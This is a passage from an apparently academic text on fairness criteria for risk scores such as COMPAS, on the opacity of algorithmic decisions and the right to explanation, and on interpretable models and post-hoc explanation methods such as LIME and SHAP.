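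The proof assumes that people with the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people without it have the same average score, y, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If one group's base rate is 50 percent, then 1 − x = y. If the other's is 20 percent, then 1 − x = 4y. Both equations can hold only if y is 0 and x is 1, so everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone without it must score 0, which is perfect prediction.

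The proof applies however the scores are produced, whether by a judge or by software. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

How far a score must fall short of the three conditions depends partly on its accuracy. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) add up a score's departures from the conditions, giving more weight to those where both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome, if the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, the total equals its mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome is spread between the groups. Halving the error therefore halves the total, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another.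 However, unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other, so a small total does not guarantee that each part is small.

### The argument that fairness is impossible

Some scholars have concluded from these results that no realistic score can be fair. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A fair score must be calibrated within each group.
2. A fair score must also make each kind of error equally often in each group.
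3. No score can do both unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.
4. Real decisions about people almost never meet either exception.
5. Therefore almost no real score is fair.

The third step is a mathematical result (for a simple flag, it uses equal predictive values instead of calibration). The fourth is hard to deny in general, though the recorded base rates in a particular case may be wrong. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the first two steps or treat fairness as a matter of degree, as Elzayn and Goldin do. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude only that almost any score will be open to natural criticisms on the grounds of bias, and such criticisms may be mistaken.

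There is some reason to accept each of the first two steps. If a rating of 7 meant a 60 percent chance of arrest for black defendants and 40 percent for white ones, a judge who wanted accurate estimates would have to consider race when reading it. In support of the second step, Chouldechova calculates the harm that unequal error rates can cause. If a court added ten months to the sentence of everyone rated higher risk, then at the error rates ProPublica reported, black defendants who would not have been arrested again would serve about 4.5 extra months on average, and white defendants in the same position about 2.3.

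### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues against the second step in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He looks for a prediction that everyone would call fair and checks which statistical criteria it violates. If a perfectly fair prediction can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.

In his example, each person receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do better, and the predictor never takes the room into account.

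Suppose room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. In room A, the predictor wrongly flags three of the ten people who get tails and misses one of the ten who get heads. In room B, it wrongly flags four and misses four. The false positive rates are therefore 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent, and the positive predictive values are 75 and 60 percent.

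The errors differ because most people in room A have coins that are easy to predict, while everyone in room B has a coin close to even. It would be odd to call this unfair to the people in room B. The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, satisfying only calibration within groups. This gives Northpointe limited support, since equal predictive value is one of the ten violated criteria.

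Hedden claims only that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair. He accepts that they may be evidence of unfairness, such as a score's reliance on proxies for race. He also admits that the rooms in his example differ from races, which have a history of oppression and influence the features used to calculate a score.

### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that this difference matters more than Hedden allows. One can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but nobody can repeatedly release a defendant to see how often she reoffends, so COMPAS has to estimate her risk from other people's records. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging someone by other people's behaviour conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual, although other considerations can outweigh that right. Such predictions might therefore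 have to meet extra conditions to be fair, including conditions on who suffers from the errors, even if predictions about coins do not.

The reply identifies a real gap in the argument from coins, but a second version of the case in Hedden's article meets part of the objection. This version starts with any calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults or new crimes, and randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms. The rooms may again have different error rates, and it still seems wrong to say that the algorithm is unfair to anyone because of their room. These predictions do rest on other people's records, but the random assignment cannot reproduce the link between race and the features that the score uses. Viganò and colleagues are therefore right that Hedden has not cleared COMPAS, but their argument does not by itself establish that error rates must be equal.

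Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration, the criterion Hedden keeps, does not make a score mean the same thing for everyone, as its defenders claim, because each person belongs to many groups. Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, 80 percent of white people and 80 percent of black people have the outcome, so the score is calibrated by race. But the figure is only 67.5 percent for women and 70 percent for white women of 20. Calibration by race does not determine which of these figures is Emily's risk, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong can always be treated as a group.

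In ProPublica's data, 47.5 percent of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. A rating meant roughly the same for black and white defendants, as the company argued in its defence, but a judge who read "high risk" the same way for both sexes would have overestimated how likely women were to reoffend.

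Hu's argument weakens the usual reason for valuing calibration more than it weakens calibration as a practical test. A court cannot check calibration for every imaginable group, but it can check by race, sex and age. A large discrepancy in any of these would give judges a reason to interpret the same score differently for different groups. It is less clear whether such a discrepancy is always unfair. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring people do not think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

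According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness requires equal care for each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives (wrong flags) to false negatives (misses) as initial evidence of unfairness. In the worked example with two groups of 1,000, the ratio is the same, since one group has 150 of each error and the other has 60 of each. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged more black defendants than it missed (805 against 532), but it missed more white defendants than it wrongly flagged (461 against 349). A single cut-off can produce this pattern without any lack of care, because a group with more people above the cut-off will tend to have more wrong flags and fewer misses. The pattern is a good reason to investigate a tool, but it does not show by itself that the tool is unfair.

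### Arrests and offences

All these calculations treat a new arrest as if it were a new crime. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis. In the FBI statistics she cites, American police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some defendants with no new arrest probably did offend again. Some with a new arrest may have been innocent.

Suppose that 40 percent of the people in each of two groups commit another crime, and that the police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group but only a quarter in the other. The recorded base rates will be 20 and 10 percent. A tool that scores everyone in the first group at 20 percent and everyone in the second at 10 percent will be calibrated against arrests, even though the groups are equally likely to reoffend. Judges who rely on it will treat the more closely policed group as twice as dangerous.

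Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's error rates therefore both depend on arrests being an equally good measure of crime for black and white defendants. If police were more likely to miss the crimes of white defendants, more of the white defendants counted as correctly rated low risk had in fact reoffended, and COMPAS was more lenient to white offenders than the table suggests. The bias might also run the other way for some kinds of crime. Nobody can settle this with the data ProPublica used. The true base rates may also be closer together than the recorded ones, in which case the criteria would conflict less for crimes than for arrests.

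### Whether a fair score deserves reliance

A score can meet every criterion of equal treatment and still be useless. If two groups have the same base rate, giving everyone that rate as their score satisfies all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions but doesn't help a judge identify who is dangerous. COMPAS does only slightly better. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the one with the higher COMPAS rating reoffended sooner 63.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The figures for white and black defendants were almost identical, at 62.5 and 62.3 percent. Northpointe's own study had described accuracy in this range as low to moderate.

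A judge who ignores the score still has to estimate the risk. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which risk assessment tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. The impossibility results also apply to judges. A fair comparison would measure judges' error rates by race too, which is harder because judges seldom write down a probability.

Whether an error does harm also depends on how the court uses the score. Some American courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A false positive then gives a person support she did not need, whereas at a bail hearing it may put her in jail. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, therefore treats the fairness of a prediction and the fairness of the decision based on it as separate problems. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*,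 argues that fairness looks impossible because people examine one decision procedure in isolation. If a county detained fewer people at every level of risk, for example, wrong flags would harm fewer people, even with the same formula.

Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, saying that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people. That seems too strong when the judge at a bail hearing follows the score closely, since each false positive may put someone in jail. The claim is more plausible where judges often ignore the score.

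If a trustworthy system is one that can meet commitments set in advance, arithmetic limits what its maker can truthfully promise. Northpointe could have promised a court roughly equal predictive values by race and, measured by recorded arrests, kept that promise, but it could not also have promised equal error rates. A court that wanted equal error rates would have needed a different tool, or a different cut-off for each race, and would have had to accept that a higher-risk label then meant different things for black and white defendants.

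## What makes a system a black box, and whether people are owed reasons

Staff at Northpointe, which built COMPAS, could read the formula behind it, but the system was a black box to judges and defendants, who could not. Opacity is always relative to a particular person, and whether anything can be done about it depends on who that person is and what keeps them from understanding the system.

### Secrecy, training and scale

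Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traces opacity to three causes. A company or government may keep how a system works secret. The person affected may lack the training to read code or statistics. Or even experts may be unable to follow the system's computation, because mathematical optimisation over a great many variables at once does not match the way people reason.

A neural network that takes thirty yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant can receive more than a billion combinations of answers, and it can respond differently to each. A late payment might count heavily against a renter with two jobs and hardly at all against a homeowner with one. A loan officer explains a refusal by naming one or two facts, such as a low income, that count the same way for nearly everyone, but there may be no such short list of facts that explains the network's decision.

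Publishing the code would end the secrecy but would not help an applicant who cannot read it. An expert could read it for her but may still be unable to find a reason for the decision in millions of weights. While a vendor keeps its model confidential, outsiders also cannot tell whether it is a simple table of points or a network that even the vendor's engineers do not understand.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more general definition while studying computer simulations in science. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not know all the elements relevant to knowledge of the process, so it can become transparent to her as she learns more. It is essentially opaque if a being like her could never know them all.

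This definition can apply to human organizations as well as machines. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* applies it to the human computers who calculated mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each needed to understand only one step, so the whole process could be opaque to them, though the mathematician in charge could in principle check all of it. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about bureaucracies, which help a state see its population but also create new opacity of Humphreys's kind. A rejected applicant may find a bank's credit department as opaque as its software.

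### The algorithm, the code and the run

The relevant elements depend on what a person is trying to do. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training, and asks what skilled people may not know about a system even when they have access to it. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. People can lack it even when they wrote every line of the code themselves. Climate models, for example, grow over time as scientists join separate models of oceans, ice and clouds. Programmers add patches with no basis in theory to make the parts work together, and eventually nobody can state exactly which algorithm the whole program follows.

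Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same mathematical model in two standard software packages. They knew what both packages were meant to calculate, but they had to compare the results to discover coding errors that their field had overlooked.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data from a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or code would not reveal this. Similarly, a court's risk score can be wrong because someone entered another person's arrests in the defendant's file.

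Creel uses these distinctions to criticise Humphreys, who described opaque computations as too fast for people to follow and suggested that slowing them down would make them transparent. She replies that speed cannot be the obstacle, because computers do even simple sums too fast for people to watch, and a programmer can inspect those afterwards. Seeing every step is also not always enough. A patient observer could trace how each artificial neuron in a small neural network responds to a picture and still not know what rule the network follows, why it classified the picture correctly, or how much each neuron contributed.

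A person can have one of the three kinds of knowledge without the others, and different people need different kinds. An applicant who wants to know what a bank looks for needs at least an outline of the algorithm. If the bank has confused her with someone with the same name, she needs to see the data used in her case, because the algorithm alone would not reveal the mistake.

### Complexity, unpredictability and secrecy

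People often call a system a black box when they mean that it is complicated, erratic or confidential. Opacity often accompanies these properties, but each of the four can occur without the other three:

- **Complexity.** A program that applies a published tax code may contain thousands of rules. An accountant can still predict the bill and trace any figure in it back to the rules that produced it.
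- **Unpredictability.** A school fills its last place by drawing a numbered ball in public. Nobody can say beforehand which child will get the place, but afterwards everyone knows why she got it.
- **Secrecy.** A lender tells applicants that it refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and why, but keeps its source code confidential. The applicants know the reason for a refusal without seeing the code.
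- **Opacity.** The same lender publishes its rule only as a short formula. An applicant who never learned algebra may notice that people with missed payments are always refused, yet be unable to work out why.

A company can publish everything it has and remain opaque to the people it makes decisions about, so the last example matters in practice even if it looks contrived.

### The argument for a right to explanation

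In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT to improve its schools. The model scored teachers to help the city decide whom to dismiss. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in the city, asked how it could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that it could not. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit is justified if it protects an important interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and does so at a cost that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear. Her argument can be set out in six steps:

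1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to look after their own interests within an institution.
2. This interest gives them a claim on institutions that hold power over them and that they cannot reasonably avoid.
3. Opaque decisions threaten the interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than any alternative.
5. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
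6. Therefore people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Informed self-advocacy covers several abilities. A woman refused a loan may want to know what to change before she applies again, to contest the refusal as mistaken or unfair, or to have a say in what the rules should be. Without reasons, she has to guess what to change and whether she has grounds to object. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Danaher worries that people ruled by algorithms they do not understand may become superstitious, like those who once danced to bring rain.

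In the second step, the right to an explanation applies only to institutions such as courts, welfare offices and lenders, so it does not cover film recommenders. For the third step, Vredenburgh cites a trial of automated welfare decisions in Indiana. People received notices that said "failure to cooperate". In the past they could have called a caseworker to learn which form or signature was missing, but under the new system they had nobody to ask.

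The fourth step needs the most defence, because evidence of wrongdoing is easier to get than an explanation and can sometimes serve the same purpose. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs that required a personality test and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him that his test result was "red", the lowest grade. Without an explanation from any employer, his father complained to the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Vredenburgh answers that the father was a retired lawyer. Most people in Behm's position would not have known what the result meant. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this use of it is doubtful. To contest the decision, she needs to know both the rule and the reason that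 supposedly justifies it.

To do better next time, a person needs to know what generally leads to the outcome the rule rewards. For example, a loan applicant benefits from learning what helps borrowers repay, and whether the lender gives more weight to total debt or to income.

### What an explanation would cost

The fifth step poses a dilemma. A detailed explanation tailored to each person would be expensive for the institution and hard for most people to use. A short, general one would be cheap and clear but might leave out whatever went wrong in a particular case.

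Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their rules at a high level, which is roughly Creel's functional transparency, and that people have free access to experts who can help them use the information. Several legal systems already impose duties of this kind. American credit law, for example, requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing someone credit. An Australian program for recovering welfare payments shows how much people can learn from knowing a general rule. The government's software divided people's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could recognise the mistake in their own debt notices without a personal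 explanation.

That example favours Vredenburgh's proposal, because the rule was simple and the error was in the rule itself. A general description would be less useful to someone whose file contains a false record. Vredenburgh relies on experts to notice patterns across many cases, and an isolated mistake would not appear as a pattern. To find the mistake, the affected person would at least have to see the data about herself.

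Some models are hard to describe even at a high level. For these, Vredenburgh lets the requirement for explanation vary with the stakes. When a decision imposes serious harms or denies people something they are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave them unable to learn how to comply. When a decision distributes important benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided it puts competitors on a roughly equal footing. She also admits that a right to explanation is of little use without a right of appeal.

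### Aspirin, lithium and the patient's reasons

The strongest challenge to the need for explanations comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that when knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it often is in medicine, verifying that something works can matter more than explaining how. Some commentators hold that doctors should not trust a diagnostic program on accuracy alone, and that someone must be able to justify its recommendations, but London points out that medicine does not meet this standard now. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

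London's examples are a good argument against demanding to know the mechanism, and they show that an accurate opaque system can be worth using. But a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can still tell a patient that she is getting it because she has had episodes of mania and trials found that the drug helps people with that history. If the history is wrong, the patient can say so. A program that reports only "bipolar disorder, 91 percent" gives her nothing comparable to correct, even if careful trials have established its accuracy. The examples therefore do little to weaken the applicant's and the patient's reason for wanting an explanation.

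In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems come to surpass doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with those of the systems. But a doctor who follows a black box cannot give the patient the information they would both need to decide together.

If the most accurate systems are the least understandable, insisting on explanations may lead to avoidable deaths, so some writers call a preference for understandable systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, replies that accuracy in a test is not the same as benefit to patients. Doctors may decline to use a program they cannot understand, or may misread its output, so a slightly less accurate system that they use well could save more people. Clinical trials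 are needed to find out whether it would, and the answer may differ from one disease to another.

### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, objects to making explicability a general requirement for AI. In his view, whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing. Requiring all AI to be explicable would therefore forbid useful systems whose outputs need no explanation. He mentions a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

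Robbins says that this program cannot cause harm, since at worst it misses a case that would have gone unnoticed anyway. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rely on the program to alert them and miss cases they would otherwise have caught. His other main example is a program that detects cancerous moles. A false alarm leads only to a biopsy, which reveals the error. But a mole that the program wrongly calls harmless may get no biopsy, and Robbins reports that such a program performed worse on dark skin. Neither problem calls for a ban, and better testing would address both more directly than an explanation would. The examples support Robbins's main point, but they also show that few medical uses are as free of risk as he suggests.

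He thinks decisions that do require explanations should not be left to machine learning at all, so his position does not defend opaque lending or sentencing. He also argues that explainable systems would not help, because a person can judge whether a system's reasons are acceptable only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. If she knows that, programmers can write those considerations into an ordinary program, and nobody needs machine learning.

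This argument's conclusion is too strong. A bank may know that income and missed payments are proper grounds for refusing a loan, and that race is not, without knowing how much weight to give each proper ground. It can learn the weights from past loans and still reject a model that relies on an improper ground.

Robbins also disagrees with Vredenburgh about who should receive an explanation. He wants to keep a human in control, so he thinks it should go to the doctor or loan officer who uses the system. He notes that an applicant who is told her debts are too high relative to her income usually cannot judge whether they are high enough to justify a refusal. That is a reason to give her an adviser, as Vredenburgh suggests, but it may not justify telling her nothing, since she has more motive than a loan officer to look for mistakes in her file.

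The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Danaher and Robbins with a related distinction between decisions whose procedure matters in itself and those where only the quality of the result matters. Detecting a tumour is mostly the second kind, since patients care most that the answer is right. In a criminal trial the procedure matters in itself, because a defendant convicted without hearing the case against him is wronged even if he is guilty. Lending is harder to place. A bank might say it cares only about repayment, but an applicant can reasonably want both a correct answer and a chance to reply. OsloMet's *AI and explainability, a non-problem?* notes that people may also dispute whether a given decision needs an explanation at all, though it treats this as a subject for further work, not an objection to Robbins.

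Other critics doubt that a general right to explanation would achieve its purpose. Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) argues that the explanations people have moral reason to want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. According to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the legal scholar Aziz Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

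Checking outcomes is essential for finding bias, as the audits of COMPAS and the health algorithm showed, and neither audit needed the system's formula. But outcome checks protect people as a group. A credit score can be well calibrated over thousands of borrowers and still be wrong about one woman because it counts a debt she never owed. She is usually the only person who both knows about the error and has a reason to dispute it, and she can do so only if someone tells her that the debt counted against her.

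### What courts have ordered

Courts have mostly considered the narrower question of whether a company's trade secrets can keep a person from learning the grounds for a decision.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had referred to his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. The court upheld the sentence without requiring Northpointe to disclose how it weighted the answers, finding it sufficient that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record used in the report. It forbade judges to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required reports containing the scores to include written warnings. These must state, among other things, that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on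 data about groups, and that studies had raised questions about their treatment of minorities. The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they give a defendant no way to find an error in the calculation.

A federal court in Texas took a stricter view in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district used a secret program to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and dismissed teachers with low scores. The court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Data-entry mistakes or faulty code could make a score wrong, and the district would not correct one teacher's score because doing so could change everyone else's. The court did not order the vendor to reveal its code, however. It reasoned that if an agency cannot use a secret algorithm and also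 give its employees a fair procedure, the remedy is to end the policy and let the algorithm stay secret. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

The two rulings involve different stakes and different stages of a case, so they do not strictly conflict, but Loomis was given less access to the reasoning behind his score than the Texas court thought teachers needed to defend their jobs.

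The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender had refused a German a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know the method. The court did not decide how much SCHUFA had to disclose.

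In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear and accessible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this duty, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's right.

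The ruling treats opacity as relative to the affected person, since a formula she cannot understand does not count as an explanation. It requires more than Vredenburgh does in that it concerns the use of this customer's own data, but less in that a lender could comply by telling an applicant that her address lowered her score, without saying why an address should count.

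## What explanations of a black box can show

A lender that must give an applicant reasons for its decision can use a model simple enough to read, or it can use a complicated model and explain its outputs with a separate method. Such an explanation can be wrong about how the model reached an output, even when the output is correct.

### Models simple enough to read

An interpretable model is one that a person can follow from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a defendant in Broward County will be arrested within two years. This is the whole model:

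- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS learned these rules from data. It searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

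where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS rule out most of them unexamined, and it found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

Rudin reports that this model and COMPAS have similar false positive and false negative rates in Broward County, although COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. They also recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that these people were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent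 for COMPAS.

COMPAS therefore adds little to what a judge could work out from a defendant's age and record. This alone is weak evidence for simple models in general, because COMPAS is wrong about one defendant in three and so is not hard to match. Rudin also cites wider comparisons in which complicated machine learning methods predicted reoffending no better than simple ones, whichever definition of reoffending the researchers used.

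A defendant can check the rules against her own file in a minute, and she can also object to them. The model predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including one who has never been in trouble, and many people would call that unjust. With a readable model, they can at least see the rule they are arguing about. A judge can also see what a readable model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of 130-item questionnaires will contain an error.

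### When a readable model costs accuracy

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. A neural network was more accurate than a model made of readable rules. But AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, computer scientist Rich Caruana's account of the project, describes the readable model's surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

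The doctors on the project thought the pattern was real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that the hospital treated those patients immediately and aggressively, often in intensive care, and fewer of them died as a result. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made asthma patients look safe. Testing on held-back records could not reveal this danger, because the patients in those records had received the same care.

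Caruana (2017) reasoned that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The team could have removed it, but nobody knew what other harmful patterns the network had learned that the rules had not revealed. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) points out that such a model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

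Caruana's team later developed a kind of model between the two. A generalised additive model adds up separate contributions, such as f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure), where each f is a curve learned from the data. A doctor who sees that the graph for asthma slopes the wrong way can correct it. Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* reports that such models, with some terms for pairs of inputs, are often as accurate as full-complexity models.

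Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, whereas Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, say that simple methods such as logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, are often significantly less accurate. The two claims are largely compatible, because Rudin's applies to data with meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests, that an analyst has prepared well. Logistic regression gives age a single slope, so it fits badly if risk stays flat until 65 and then climbs. An analyst who notices this can divide age into bands and recover most of the lost accuracy. Extra work can therefore close much of the accuracy gap, though Rudin admits that the work can be considerable.

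That labour can also improve predictions. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm.

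The belief that interpretability comes at the expense of accuracy is more plausible for photographs, sound and free text. A single pixel means nothing alone, so no short list of rules about pixels will recognise a tumour. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks perform much better on images, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. A bank that bases its decisions on income and debts therefore has a weaker excuse for a black box than an employer whose software reads résumés. As of 2018, Rudin had not met a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box. That is one researcher's experience, but it supports her milder proposal that anyone introducing a black box should have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

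### Explaining one refusal afterwards

A bank that keeps its neural network can use a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and receives a risk score of 34 percent. The bank refuses everyone above 30 percent. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the network in the neighbourhood of a single case. An analyst creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant, runs them through the network and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the versions closest to her. More precisely, the analyst looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the network, L measures how badly g matches it, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For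 this applicant, with amounts in thousands of dollars, the result might be:

risk = 38 − 0.5 × income + 0.8 × debts

The formula gives her a risk of 38 − 20 + 16 = 34 percent. For people with incomes and debts close to hers, each extra $1,000 of debt adds 0.8 percentage points of risk, and each extra $1,000 of income subtracts 0.5. The formula may be useless for someone who earns $200,000.

The analyst also has to choose the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a different network's score jumps when debts pass $15,000 and is flat everywhere else. If the altered versions all owe between $19,000 and $21,000, debt will seem not to matter. If they owe between $10,000 and $30,000, it will seem to matter a great deal. Each formula describes its own neighbourhood correctly, but an applicant who receives only one would not know that a different neighbourhood could give a different answer.

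**SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides credit for a score among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Suppose the network's average score for past borrowers is 20 percent, so there are 14 points to explain. If the analyst keeps the applicant's income but replaces her debts with those of other borrowers, the average score is 28 percent. If the analyst keeps her debts and replaces her income instead, the average is 22 percent. The credit each input receives depends on which one the analyst adds first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders.

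| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 28 − 20 = 8 | 34 − 28 = 6 |
| Debts first | 34 − 22 = 12 | 22 − 20 = 2 |
| Average | 10 | 4 |

The credits always add up to the gap, here 10 + 4 = 14. With many inputs, there are too many combinations of kept and replaced values to try, so software usually estimates the averages. A credit does not predict how much the score would change if that input were replaced. Replacing the applicant's debts with those of other borrowers would lower her score by 6 points on average, even though her debts receive a credit of 4.

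Filling in the missing values also raises a problem when inputs are related. For example, a model might use neighbourhood but not race in a town with two neighbourhoods, each home to one race. If the analyst fills in race at random, the score never changes, so race gets no credit. If the analyst fills in only values that fit the known ones, race is as informative as neighbourhood and gets half the credit. The first method shows which inputs the model uses. Someone looking for a proxy may prefer the second, because it shows what information predicts the model's output.

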